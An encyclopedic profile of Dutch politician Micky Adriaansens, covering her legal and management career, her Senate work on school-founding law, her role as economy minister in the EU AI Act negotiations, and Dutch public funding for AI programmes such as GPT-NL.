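# Micky Adriaansens: her career and her record as Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy

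## Education, work and the Senate before she became minister

Micky Adriaansens (born in Schiedam on 1 March 1964) is a Dutch lawyer, manager and politician who served as Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy from 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024. She belongs to the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), the centre-right liberal party that Mark Rutte led for most of that time. Her record is relevant to European AI policy because her ministry was involved in negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, and in the Dutch state's funding of AI research and of companies' use of AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024; most of the negotiations took place during her term.

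The Dutch parliament has two houses. Voters directly elect the 150 members of the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), where ministers answer for their policy. The Senate (Eerste Kamer) has 75 members, chosen mainly by the provincial councils, and takes up a bill only after the House has passed it. Senators can accept or reject a bill but cannot amend it, so before voting they question the minister and try to get promises on the record about how the government will apply the law.

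Rutte's fourth cabinet, a coalition of the VVD with the liberal D66 and two Christian democratic parties, CDA and ChristenUnie, took office on 10 January 2022. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy dealt with business, innovation, telecommunications, the digital economy, energy and climate. Rob Jetten of D66 held a separate ministerial post for climate and energy inside the same ministry, so Adriaansens did not run climate policy day to day. She worked mostly on industry, innovation and the digital economy, and shared responsibility for AI with Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary (junior minister) for digitalisation.

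### Law, consulting and care

Adriaansens studied health policy and management at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 1983 to 1988, and Dutch law alongside it from 1984 to 1991, according to her official CV, the Government of the Netherlands' *Micky Adriaansens*. After a year at a small Rotterdam consultancy, she worked at the law firm AKD from 1991 to 1999 as a lawyer and insolvency administrator, the person a court puts in charge of a bankrupt company to sell its remaining assets and pay its creditors. In 1995 and 1996 she took a postgraduate specialisation in insolvency law at Nijmegen.

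Sources differ on where she practised. Her CV lists AKD in Rotterdam, but the Senate's president said in a May 2020 speech that she had practised in Utrecht.

In 1999 she joined Twynstra Gudde, a management consultancy in Amersfoort, as a senior consultant on health care. She was director of nursing and assistance at Amant, a home-care organisation in Amersfoort, from 2003 to 2005, and then director of the physiotherapists' professional association KNGF until 2009. From 2009 to 2016 she chaired the board of Triade, a care institution in the province of Flevoland. She returned to Twynstra Gudde in 2016 as chair of the board and led the firm until she became minister. From 1 September 2020 she and Frank van Es formed a two-person leadership team, according to Consultancy.eu's *Frank van Es appointed to Board of TwynstraGudde* (2020).

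It is hard to judge how well she did these jobs, because the CV and the president's sketch list her posts but give no accounts, reorganisations, growth or losses at KNGF, Triade or Twynstra Gudde. They show that she spent some eighteen years in management, most of them in care. The only distinction the president mentioned was the medal of honour that the municipality of Laren gave her in 2017 for her years as president of the local hockey club. He also quoted her as telling a regional newspaper that her ambition was to get people moving without deciding the movement for them. This is a fair summary of a liberal temperament, but the remark was about sport and so is limited evidence.

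Her supervisory posts were closer to her later work as minister. Dutch companies and institutions commonly have a supervisory board, separate from management, that appoints the directors and checks their work. From 2018 to 2022 Adriaansens sat on the supervisory boards of InsingerGilissen, a private bank, and PGGM, a large Dutch institutional investor that manages pension money for the care sector. Her other seats were mostly in care, including the Albert Schweitzer hospital (2001 to 2005), the mental health organisation GGNet (2012 to 2018) and the care organisation Amsta (2016 to 2020). None of the posts on her CV was in a technology company or in digital policy.

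Neither the CV nor the Senate's account lists a post for her in Zeeland or at HZ University of Applied Sciences. The university's *Samenstelling Raad van Toezicht* (2019), a list of its supervisory board on 21 January 2019, does not include her either. Her known post in higher education came after her time as minister, when Nyenrode Business University (2025) made her its chair.

### Chairing health, speaking on schools and justice

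Adriaansens took her seat in the Senate on 11 June 2019, at the age of 55. It was her first political office, and she held it alongside her job at Twynstra Gudde. She became chair of the committee on health, welfare and sport, an obvious choice given her career, and within a year the coronavirus pandemic had made it one of the Senate's busiest committees. As chair she led the discussions and mostly stayed out of them, though the Senate's president guessed in his farewell speech, printed in the proceedings of 22 March 2022, that she must sometimes have wanted to join in. When she did speak for the VVD, it was on bills about justice and security and about education, mainly primary and secondary schools. She said she liked the legal side of the Senate's work because it let her go into depth and "just do some puzzling again".

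Her maiden speech on 12 May 2020 is the best evidence of how she approached her work in the Senate. The Senate had moved to the Ridderzaal, the medieval hall in The Hague, so that members could keep a metre and a half apart. It was debating the Wet meer ruimte voor nieuwe scholen, a bill to give more room to new schools.

Article 23 of the Dutch constitution protects the freedom to found a school, and the state funds private schools as well as public ones if they meet its conditions. One condition had long been that a new school belong to a recognised *richting*, a religious or philosophical current such as Protestantism. Officials estimated demand for the new school from existing schools of the same *richting*, without asking parents about the new school itself. Oberon, Kohnstamm Instituut and KBA Nijmegen's *Evaluatie Wet Meer Ruimte voor Nieuwe Scholen* (2026) gives the example of a town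 with Dalton and Jenaplan schools that had no place for a Montessori school, because all three teaching methods were classed as "general private". The bill dropped the *richting* requirement. Founders would instead have to show that parents in the area wanted their school, and the education inspectorate would judge their plans before the state paid any money.

Adriaansens supported this, partly on historical grounds. She pointed out that the constitution had never required the state to plan schools by *richting*. The rule originated almost a century earlier in an attempt to save money on pupils' travel allowances, and lawmakers made it a condition for funding secondary schools in 1968 and primary schools in 1985. By 2020 there were fifteen recognised currents, while parents cared more and more about distance, quality and teaching method. She added that she would hardly dare disagree, since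 the idea went back to Annemarie Jorritsma, the leader of her Senate group, who had co-signed a motion on the subject 27 years before.

Adriaansens spent most of the speech, however, on what might go wrong, and her main worry was segregation. Research by Sietske Waslander and Edith Hooge, among others, had found that giving parents more choice can further separate children by ethnic background and level of education. The government's answer was to make founders say how they would discuss segregation with the municipality and other schools, and to have all of them meet at least once a year. Adriaansens thought a founder could easily dodge this by staying away from the meeting, or by attending and contributing nothing. She called an increase in segregation a real risk and said the country could not wait five years for an evaluation before acting.

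She also asked whether a new school could opt out of the regional cooperation on which special-needs education and youth care depended, and whether the high threshold for parental interest would keep new ideas out of regions with falling pupil numbers. She doubted the value of requiring board members to submit a certificate of good conduct, since a clean record does not show that somebody can govern a school. She disagreed with the government that signed declarations from parents and market research were equivalent measures of demand, and asked which was more reliable.

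Other senators took the segregation problem further than she did. Esther-Mirjam Sent of the Labour Party (PvdA) relied on a position paper by two associations for public education, Vereniging Openbaar Onderwijs and VOS/ABB's *Meer Ruimte voor Nieuwe Scholen = meer ruimte voor segregatie* (2020), whose title equates more room for new schools with more room for segregation. Ruard Ganzevoort of the green party GroenLinks shared the concern but did not draw the same conclusion. He asked whether the minister could give extra weight to a municipality's formal opinion on a proposed school, according to the Eerste Kamer's full record of the debate, *Meer ruimte voor nieuwe scholen*. Bastiaan van Apeldoorn of the Socialist Party pressed the education minister, Arie Slob, on whether anyone could stop a school in advance because it would divide rich and poor. Slob conceded that a school which met the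 legal requirements could open, but argued that the existing law did even less because it included no questions for founders about segregation.

That was a reasonable point about the old law, but it did not answer the objection Adriaansens had raised in the afternoon, that the new duties were easy to evade. When she spoke again after the dinner break, she settled for less, saying that the bill was a step forward and did not have to cover everything. She agreed with Ganzevoort about the municipality's opinion, and added that if a minister refused a school because of that opinion, a court might overturn the refusal too easily. She asked whether the minister could make it firmer, perhaps through the inspectorate and outside this law.

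A week later, on 19 May 2020, the Senate passed the bill. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Meer ruimte voor nieuwe scholen* (2020), the VVD voted in favour with GroenLinks, D66, the CDA, ChristenUnie and four smaller groups. Labour, the Socialists, the pensioners' party 50PLUS and the radical-right PVV and Forum for Democracy voted against. The law took effect for secondary schools in November 2020 and for primary schools in February 2021.

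### What became of her objections

The evaluation that Adriaansens had not wanted to wait for appeared in 2026 and can be compared with her speech on almost every point. Oberon, Kohnstamm Instituut and KBA Nijmegen found that the number of new primary schools had risen from an average of 14 a year to 26, or 18 excluding existing branches that had become independent. They found no clear change at secondary level.

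Her fear of segregation has so far not come true in primary education, where the researchers found only a very limited, local increase connected with new schools. Pupils at new primary schools are more alike in origin than those at the schools around them, but this was already so under the old rules, and there are now more such schools. In secondary education, segregation rose after new schools opened, but this finding rests on two schools in two medium-sized cities, and other causes could easily explain the rise. These findings are early, as none of the new schools had reached full size, and the researchers declined to draw firm conclusions.

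She looks more perceptive on procedure. Municipalities mostly do not submit the formal opinion that she and Ganzevoort wanted to strengthen, and many are dissatisfied because they think it has too little influence. Founders nearly always talk to the municipality and neighbouring school boards, so few stay away as she had feared. Her other point, that taking part in talks is not the same as cooperating, has held up better. In the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to the House dated 2 July, the state secretary for education reported that the parties often fail to cooperate and promised stricter requirements for the talks. New initiatives also cluster in the cities, above all in the west. That fits her worry about shrinking regions, although founders would probably look for pupils in cities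 under any rules.

Her question about measuring demand remains open because almost every founder collects declarations from parents and hardly anyone has tried market research.

According to the same letter, 96 schools have opened since 2023. The inspectorate rated 70 of them satisfactory and 23 unsatisfactory or very weak, with three judgments pending. It had re-inspected ten of the 23, and all ten passed. The government is keeping the law but preparing changes, mainly to give municipalities more time to find a building. It will not give municipalities a say in whether a school may open, because that would require changing the constitution.

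### Appointment

Adriaansens took the oath as minister on 10 January 2022 and gave up her Senate seat, since the constitution forbids holding both positions. She had been in politics for two and a half years and had never sat in the House of Representatives, where she would have to defend her policy. Eric van der Burg, the other VVD senator who joined the cabinet that day, had worked in politics for four decades.

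The Senate said goodbye to both of them on 22 March. Its president, Jan Anthonie Bruijn, said he had been sorry to see them go. He remarked that five of the cabinet's 29 members had at some time sat in the Senate, which he had not seen mentioned in the commentary on the cabinet's diversity. In her maiden speech, Adriaansens had said that she liked jumping in at the deep end, preferably without armbands. Bruijn said she had now jumped again, but that law, consulting, management and the Senate had earned her all three Dutch swimming diplomas, and he trusted her to keep her head above water. Bruijn was a fellow member of the VVD speaking on a ceremonial occasion, so his remarks are weak evidence of what people outside the party expected of her. The experience he listed was that of a manager and a lawyer, and did not include economic policy or technology.

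## Her part in the European AI Act

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act was almost nine months old when Adriaansens became minister, and the previous cabinet had settled a first Dutch assessment of it in May 2021. Civil servants did much of the work, and Lisa Vermeer had coordinated the Dutch position from the economics ministry since 2021. Vermeer's slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), list 37 discussions and seven written rounds among the member states up to November 2022. In the spring of 2022 the Dutch ministries met every week to agree on a common line. The official papers give the view of the whole cabinet. Adriaansens's answers in parliament are better evidence of what she thought herself, although these also had to follow cabinet policy.

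The Act treats an AI system as a product and sets requirements according to what the system is for. It bans a few uses, such as harmful manipulation and unjust social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. These systems include AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical equipment, and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, school admissions, benefits and policing. The developer assesses its own compliance for most of those sensitive purposes. Chatbots and deepfakes have to be recognisable as AI. Many other systems face no requirements, according to Digital Government's *AI Act*, a Dutch government guide. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, put the high-risk share at about 15% of all AI systems.

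### Who did what

Adriaansens shared AI policy with Van Huffelen, a state secretary at the Ministry of the Interior. Broadly, Adriaansens handled companies, innovation, the data economy and how supervision was organised. Van Huffelen handled citizens' rights, the government's own algorithms and a separate treaty on AI and human rights being negotiated at the Council of Europe.

The division of work between Adriaansens and Van Huffelen was not strict. On 30 November 2022, the House committee on digital affairs questioned both about the upcoming Telecom Council, a meeting of EU ministers for telecommunications and digital policy. According to the official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), Adriaansens answered questions about police algorithms, while Van Huffelen gave the cabinet's view on a proposed ban on biometric identification, such as facial recognition.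 Van Huffelen thought a total ban went too far and wanted room for exceptions. She also supported a larger European database of high-risk systems and said she had argued for it in Brussels.

Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party wanted people to know which of their data had led to an automated decision about them. This was a gap in the Act, because its "user" is the organisation that uses an AI system, not the person affected by the result. Adriaansens said she fully shared the concern, mentioned a right to complain, and left the rest to Van Huffelen. Van Huffelen promised such explanations for decisions by the Dutch government, then suggested that Adriaansens could say more about the AI Act. Leijten replied that Adriaansens had just referred her to Van Huffelen, and announced a motion.

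At the Telecom Council six days later, the Netherlands called for attention, at the House's request, to a duty to notify citizens about high-risk AI, according to a note by the ministry's department for European and international affairs (Directie Europese en Internationale Zaken).

### The member states' agreement of December 2022

The cabinet wanted national authorities to supervise compliance with the Act, with no single European supervisor above them. Henri Bontenbal of the CDA asked what the planned AI Board, a body of national supervisors, would add if it had so little power. Adriaansens answered that it would advise and pool the member states' experience, so that supervisors would gradually reach a common level of knowledge.

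Leijten warned that if the Netherlands had higher standards than most countries, harmonisation would lower them, and that in a single market a company could always enter through the country with the lowest standard. Adriaansens called this a fair concern and said it was why the Netherlands wanted the standards in the law itself. That is a sensible answer, but how well it works depends on how strict the law turns out to be.

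Adriaansens had more doubts about the Act's exceptions for law enforcement than her colleagues' papers might suggest. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, who chaired that day's debate, objected to them. Adriaansens admitted that the balance was difficult and agreed that the exceptions should not be too broad. She said parliament would have control because a government would need a basis in national law before using one. Dekker-Abdulaziz pointed out that this was true of facial recognition but not of the exemption from registering police algorithms. Adriaansens then passed the question to the justice minister.

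She also claimed one clear Dutch success, the right of citizens to complain about an AI system. She conceded to Leijten that a complaint comes after the harm is done.

On 6 December the member states agreed unanimously on a common position for their negotiations with the European Parliament, as Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2022) reported in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*. Their comments in Computable closely matched their division of work. Adriaansens spoke of better medical diagnoses and more efficient factories, and called the agreement a good step towards the right balance between innovation and safe, reliable systems. Van Huffelen said that citizens must know when somebody is using AI and must be able to complain if they think it has harmed them.

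### The case for equal rules

Adriaansens gave the fullest account of her views in a debate of the same committee on 25 January 2023, which the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records almost word for word. Four MPs attended. She opened by saying that the afternoon was meant to focus mainly on the opportunities of AI, balanced against the risks.

Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the AI Act would punish a country that wanted to protect human rights better than the others did. She had asked a similar question in November and received an answer about strong supervision. This time Adriaansens answered directly that she was a great advocate of equality in Europe. She said human rights were a noble aim and a country would be inclined to do a little more for them, just as the Netherlands had high ambitions on climate, but she thought doing so would be very harmful to the Dutch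 position in the long run. She said the Netherlands should avoid making its own rules heavier and should work to bring other countries along.

When asked about dependence on China, she also argued that Europe is strong when the whole Union has the same rules, because systems from outside then have to meet them too. A Dutch rule has much less influence on an American or Chinese developer.

Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that human rights were vital, not only noble, and asked what the Netherlands would do if a company sold an AI for insurance that excluded people. Adriaansens said that the national supervisor would intervene, could take measures and could raise the matter in the AI Board. She added twice that they would have to watch critically whether this worked.

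The question was about an insurer that follows the European rules but still turns people away, in a country that would like to forbid this. The answer covered only insurers that break the rules. Van Huffelen came closer to answering it later that afternoon, when she noted that privacy law and the ban on discrimination already applied to AI, so a supervisor could intervene without waiting for the Act. The adopted Act classifies AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but an insurer's system could meet all the requirements for that category and still refuse some applicants.

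Adriaansens gave no evidence for her claim that stricter Dutch rules would do serious harm, or for the comparison with climate policy. Her point about influence is stronger, because a small country can probably protect more people by improving a European law than by adding to its own. She never said what the Netherlands should do if it failed to get the European law improved.

### Sandboxes and value alignment

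Queeny Rajkowski, her VVD colleague in the House, asked about regulatory sandboxes. Adriaansens described a sandbox as an agreement between a supervisor and an AI developer to work out together how the law applies to a difficult case. She called the cabinet "a believer" in them, mainly because they could help smaller companies. Sandboxes were one of the few parts of the Act on which the Netherlands had circulated its own paper. Adriaansens (2022) sent that paper to the House in October with her *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*.

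Because sandboxes help only the companies that get in, the Netherlands had pushed during the Council negotiations for each trial to end in a compulsory report. The supervisors would share these reports so that other companies could learn from them. Adriaansens gave no date for a Dutch sandbox and said that the ministry and the supervisors were still working out the design.

Rajkowski gave an example of why companies might want one. Somebody had built an AI tool for simple court cases and obtained every approval needed to test it. The organisations that held the data still refused to share it because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. Adriaansens understood their caution but thought it a waste, and suggested that the privacy regulator could do more to reassure people about what the law allows.

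Rajkowski also asked, partly on behalf of the Party for the Animals, how to build "value alignment" into advanced AI, so that it keeps acting on values that people hold and think important. No one else raised the issue that afternoon. The other risks discussed were discrimination, privacy, copyright, market power and energy use.

Adriaansens thanked the two parties for "this innovative suggestion" and promised to bring it into EU decision-making. She thought it suited a law meant to reduce the risk of large negative effects, and said it would be good to see what form it could take. She did not say what the Netherlands would ask for. Researchers had been working on value alignment for years by then, so the word "innovative" suggests that the idea was fairly new to her.

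The timing was also awkward because the member states had fixed their common position seven weeks earlier, leaving negotiations with the European Parliament as the main way to add anything. Value alignment was not among the commitments the chair read out at the end of the debate, and nobody objected. The final Act requires the makers of the largest AI models to identify and reduce systemic risks. This is somewhat similar to Rajkowski's suggestion, but it does not prescribe which values a model should act on.

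### The WRR report and the charge of window dressing

The debate was formally about a report by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent advisory body. The WRR's *Opgave AI* (2021) described AI as a "system technology", one that changes society as a whole, and made ten recommendations in about 500 pages. The cabinet replied about a year later, on 7 October 2022. Its reply, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), came from six cabinet members, including Adriaansens and Van Huffelen.

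Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV called the cabinet's eighteen-page response window dressing. She said the cabinet had answered almost every recommendation by saying that the matter was on the agenda, that an action plan existed or that Brussels would decide. She had expected a plan with dates. Dekker-Abdulaziz objected that the government had just launched a supervisor for algorithms and a public algorithm register. Van Weerdenburg accepted that the new supervisor was a real result, but said it was the only one she could see.

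Adriaansens said she did not recognise this picture at all. She argued that governments often work by getting others to act, and she listed what the state was paying for, including €230 million for AI knowledge, innovation and talent. The cabinet would report every year, and the House could then hold it to the results. Van Weerdenburg asked why anyone would request advice from the WRR and then ignore it. Adriaansens denied ignoring it, but conceded that the report and the cabinet's own plans had developed in parallel and that the cabinet might not have connected them well enough.

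Van Weerdenburg's questions about details were more effective. The WRR wanted the government to "demystify" AI so that people would have a realistic idea of it. In its letter, the cabinet cited €200 million a year for digital skills, and Van Weerdenburg asked whether this was just the existing money for people who cannot use a computer. Adriaansens replied that people have to know how a computer works before they can use AI, and left the rest to Van Huffelen. She also could not say which annual survey the letter referred to. Van Huffelen later said that the University of Amsterdam was developing a more detailed survey of digital skills.

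The charge of "window dressing" was fair for the recommendation about understanding AI. Teaching people to apply for benefits online is worthwhile but does little to meet that recommendation, and Van Huffelen herself said that much more was necessary. The charge went too far as a verdict on the whole policy, which also included a new supervisor. Rajkowski, who had asked for the debate, began by saying that the reply might not go far enough and ended by complimenting the cabinet twice.

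The sharpest disagreement was about a separate AI coordination centre, which the WRR had recommended and both the PVV and D66 wanted. Adriaansens refused, saying the cabinet had already strengthened coordination through a committee of senior officials from different ministries, a new directorate at the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), and the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of about 500 companies, public bodies and research institutions. Van Weerdenburg called this a patchwork. She wanted one independent place where anyone could go, and she doubted that the House would learn from ministers' letters what official committees were doing.

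Adriaansens gave a better reason in her second reply. She said the House should not confuse the means with the end, which was good coordination. She argued that AI affects every ministry, and that a government that puts coordination in an outside body also moves the responsibility there. "We have taken the responsibility ourselves," she said. This sounds like the view of an experienced manager, and it is a good argument against a centre that would run policy. It is a weaker argument against Van Weerdenburg's request for a public source of expertise that could also check the government's account of itself, because ministers could have set one up and kept their responsibility.

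Adriaansens offered to let the House judge the first progress report on its reliability and results. She also agreed to write it in plain language, saying she strongly disliked strange words. Van Weerdenburg was not satisfied and requested a short plenary debate so she could submit motions.

### ChatGPT and the final text

The Commission had designed its proposal around particular uses of AI. General-purpose models such as GPT-4 did not fit this design well, because the same model can write a poem or assess a job application. Adriaansens's remarks on ChatGPT in January 2023 were about applying existing rules. When Dekker-Abdulaziz asked about systems that collect copyrighted texts and photos from the internet, Adriaansens answered that this was not allowed, because copyright applied to ChatGPT as well. She said the difficulty was how to detect it and where to report it. Her answer that it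 was not allowed went further than the law, since European copyright rules include exceptions for text and data mining.

Adriaansens was more cautious about the rule for chatbots, which would have to make clear that they are AI unless this was obvious from the context. She called that exception a grey area. People in doubt could complain to the supervisory authority, but she would have preferred to settle the matter beforehand.

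The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the final negotiations began. In September Vermeer listed foundation models, general-purpose systems and generative AI as a separate category, and warned that everything could still change, including the arrangements for supervision. The Netherlands wanted supervisory authorities to coordinate efficiently and make good use of their knowledge of each sector, much as Adriaansens had told the House the year before.

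The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, when the cabinet had already resigned and was serving as a caretaker. Adriaansens stressed that the Act was important for keeping Europe from falling behind in the global AI race, according to IO+'s *EU takes big step with the AI Act* (2023). The article only paraphrases her, so it is weak evidence, but the emphasis matches her comment a year earlier. The deal restricted facial recognition but allowed it for detecting serious crimes, which was close to the exceptions Van Huffelen had wanted. It also set fines of up to €35 million or a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover.

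The cabinet published a vision on generative AI in January 2024. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the Act in May, and it came into force in August, a month after Adriaansens left office. The Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to respect copyright and to give other developers enough information to comply with the law. National authorities supervise most AI systems, as the cabinet had preferred, but the European AI Office oversees the obligations for large models.

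### Supervision after she left

The Act's bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems and sandboxes, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The Netherlands was late in setting up national supervision, which should have been in place by August 2025. The government opened its draft implementing law for public consultation only in April 2026, with a deadline of 1 June. In a letter to the House that year (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the cabinet accepted that the law would probably take effect later than the Act required. It said it had chosen to design the supervision carefully because so many authorities had to work together.

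The draft follows the plan Adriaansens outlined in November 2022. Existing authorities would supervise AI in their own sectors, and the AP would cover areas without a clear supervisor, according to Holland High Tech's *Cabinet takes step regarding oversight of European AI rules* (2026). The AP and the National Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure would coordinate the work together, and the AP would get a director specifically for AI.

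## Public money for Dutch AI

Adriaansens argued for more investment in AI on 18 January 2024, when the cabinet presented its vision on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or computer code. In the government's announcement, she said the Netherlands must not remain "stuck on the sidelines". She said Asia and the United States were ahead and Europe would have to catch up. The Dutch had to invest more, she argued, to compete and to help steer the technology in their own society and economy.

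The Dutch government's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* supported her view that Europe lagged in AI. It attributed the dominance of American labs to their computing power, talent and data. A few companies in other EU countries were training new models, but they were behind their American and Chinese rivals.

Her claim that investing leads to setting the course is weaker. The cabinet wrote in the same document that the cost of computing power and the lack of attractive business models made it almost impossible for Dutch organisations to join these developers, and concluded that Europe had to work together. The word "only" was also too strong, since Adriaansens had told the House a year earlier that common European rules influence developers outside Europe. Her argument is stronger for AI in machines and factories, which she also mentioned, because a company can use AI well there without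 building a leading model.

### What the vision promised

The House had asked for the vision in April 2023, in a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski. Adriaansens signed the Dutch government's *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) with Van Huffelen and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf. They set out four principles: generative AI in the Netherlands should be safe, be fair, serve human wellbeing and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity.

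Hardly anyone would object to these principles, but they are little help in deciding what to pay for. The combined group of GroenLinks and Labour complained that the cabinet had described opportunities and risks at length without clearly choosing between them, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), which collects the parties' questions. The six lines of action were more practical:

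- working with companies, local government and other countries, including a European consortium for language technology
- following the technology closely, perhaps with a high-level advisory body, and asking the Social and Economic Council to study its effects on work
- putting the AI Act into practice and checking whether existing laws were sufficient
- improving knowledge and skills, keeping AI talent in the country and looking into investment in supercomputers
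- experimenting with generative AI in government, exploring a national test facility and building GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model
- making sure that regulators had the knowledge and capacity to enforce the rules

Adriaansens was not solely responsible for any of the six. Her ministry paid for GPT-NL and, with the finance ministry, managed the National Growth Fund, a state fund for projects meant to raise long-term economic growth. Her ministry was also arranging a study of the environmental effects of new AI models. When she left office, it was still exploring the advisory body with the interior and education ministries.

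The vision came with very little new money. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch to use Europe's AI Act 'immediately,' invest $222 million in sector*, that the government had set aside €204.5 million. This was the budget of AiNed, a programme that the ministers' letter listed under existing policy. The ministers left decisions on possible new measures and their funding to the next government. That was proper for a caretaker cabinet, but it meant Adriaansens was calling for more investment without being able to offer much.

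### Four programmes

AiNed is a public-private programme for AI knowledge, innovation and application. Adriaansens inherited it from the previous cabinet, which selected it in April 2021 in the Growth Fund's first round. In a written answer of 27 June 2024, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the cabinet said the fund had granted AiNed €160.5 million outright and another €44 million conditionally. The answer does not give dates for these grants, so it is unclear how much of the money her predecessors had already committed.

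D66 had asked whether a new cabinet could stop the funding. It was told that conditional grants are also legally binding, but that the cabinet pays them out only after a programme has met the conditions and the fund's advisory committee has given its opinion.

The National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) develops prototypes of AI tools for primary and secondary schools. The cabinet approved it in April 2022, three months after Adriaansens took office, and her ministry shares responsibility for it with the education ministry. The grant is €79.6 million over ten years, usually rounded to €80 million. The fund reserved a further €63 million for turning the prototypes into products for wide use in schools. This reservation is much less certain than a conditional grant because it has no legal force, and releasing the money requires a new proposal, new advice and the approval of both houses of parliament.

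ROBUST, a ten-year research programme on trustworthy machine learning, started in early 2023. It was to set up 17 research labs and train 170 doctoral students. The cabinet described it to the House without giving an amount.

GPT-NL is the programme most clearly connected with Adriaansens's ministry and term. The ministry pledged it €13.5 million from a scheme for applied research facilities, according to TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (November 2023). TNO, an applied research organisation, is building the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes.

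### Adding up the sums

These figures do not match the €230 million for AI knowledge, innovation and talent that Adriaansens cited in the House in January 2023. She probably meant AiNed, because the cabinet later described that programme in almost the same words. But AiNed's total is €25.5 million below her figure, and AiNed and NOLAI together are €54 million above it. GPT-NL does not account for the gap, because the ministry had not yet funded it at the time. She may have included a smaller programme or used an earlier allocation for AiNed, but the published amounts are not enough to confirm either.

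AiNed, NOLAI and GPT-NL together come to about €298 million, including AiNed's conditional grant but not NOLAI's reservation. Adriaansens estimated that investment in AI across the EU was about €20 billion a year. The €298 million would be 1.5% of that amount if spent in a single year, or about 0.15% a year if spread over ten years, the period of NOLAI's grant. By comparison, the Dutch economy is roughly 6% of the EU's.

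This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Netherlands. A figure for all investment in the EU presumably includes companies' own spending, and Dutch companies can also use general subsidies and tax relief for research. The Growth Fund had also awarded €560 million, most of it conditionally, to Npuls, a digital education programme that is only partly about AI. The figures are therefore not proof that the Netherlands invested less than its share, but they do suggest that these programmes were far too small to close the gap Adriaansens described.

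### Too small or too scattered

GroenLinks and Labour thought the Netherlands could matter in AI either by helping Dutch or European companies compete with the technology giants or by specialising in one application and becoming a leader in it. They asked the cabinet what specialism the country could offer. The cabinet said it shared their analysis, then listed the Netherlands AI Coalition and its seven regional hubs, AiNed, ROBUST, NOLAI and two general subsidy schemes. It spoke of "value-driven" AI but named no particular application. This is good evidence for the complaint that the effort was scattered, because the two parties had invited the cabinet to choose a specialism and it did not.

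D66 pointed out that the six lines of action contained little for start-ups and growing companies. It also asked what concrete results the publicly funded labs had produced, other than the partnerships themselves. The cabinet replied that five labs studying the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI had started in early 2023 with more than 70 organisations. It gave one lab's research question, on disinformation and journalism, and said that AiNed was still setting up its innovation labs. It was reasonable for such new labs to have little to report, but the cabinet could have said so more plainly.

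Nieuw Sociaal Contract, a party founded in 2023, asked how the cabinet would secure a good competitive position for the Netherlands in particular. The cabinet answered that the necessary investments in data and computing power were so large that they required a European approach. It had supported Commission plans to give start-ups easier access to both, and was exploring a computing facility for smaller Dutch companies. The answer was more realistic than Adriaansens's statement in January, but it made the national programmes look less important.

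Lokke Moerel, a professor of technology law at Tilburg University who has advised GPT-NL, is more critical of what happens after the first grant. In TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), she said that the Dutch are sometimes good at experimenting but reluctant to really invest. In her view, starting capital is often available, but money for the next step is much harder to get. She wants GPT-NL to scale up in a focused way instead of trying to solve ten separate problems at once. Moerel has an interest in GPT-NL getting more money, but others have raised a similar concern about the Growth Fund as a whole. In October, Monterie warned in *Gapend gat dreigt in Nederlands innovatiebeleid* (2026) that without a permanent successor to the fund, hundreds of companies and research institutions would lose support for bringing new technology to market.

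### What the money has produced

What AiNed, NOLAI and ROBUST had achieved by late 2026 is harder to establish than how much money the state had promised them. AiNed's planned innovation labs were likely to cover health care, energy, manufacturing and mobility. One NOLAI project was about how schools can keep control of teaching when they use generative AI. A Dutch doctorate usually takes about four years, so few of ROBUST's students could have finished by late 2026.

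In June 2024 the cabinet told the House that GPT-NL's developers would build the model that year and that the first applications could follow from 2025. Training did not start until June 2025, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). One likely reason is that the team wanted to use only lawfully obtained data and had to work out how as it went along. It eventually reached a paid agreement with the Dutch association of commercial news publishers, which supplied decades of articles. The team says that no other AI project has made such a deal with all the major publishers in a country.

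The training was modest in scale. The developers used 88 specialised chips and trained the model in three passes through about 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to slides by GPT-NL (2026). Each pass took around six weeks. They then trained it to follow instructions. They had about 10,000 examples written by people for this, a set they called "quite small".

In the February 2026 progress report, product manager Saskia Lensink said that GPT-NL performed better on some tasks, such as summarising, than older models like "ChatGPT-3", presumably GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Beating a model that old is a modest achievement, and the claim came from GPT-NL's own team. Lensink did not claim that GPT-NL could match the best models, and said it had to be useful in practice. In April, IO+ described it as a model for structured work in fields such as government, finance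 and defence, where control over data can matter more than flexibility. This is a more sensible aim for €13.5 million than competing with OpenAI.

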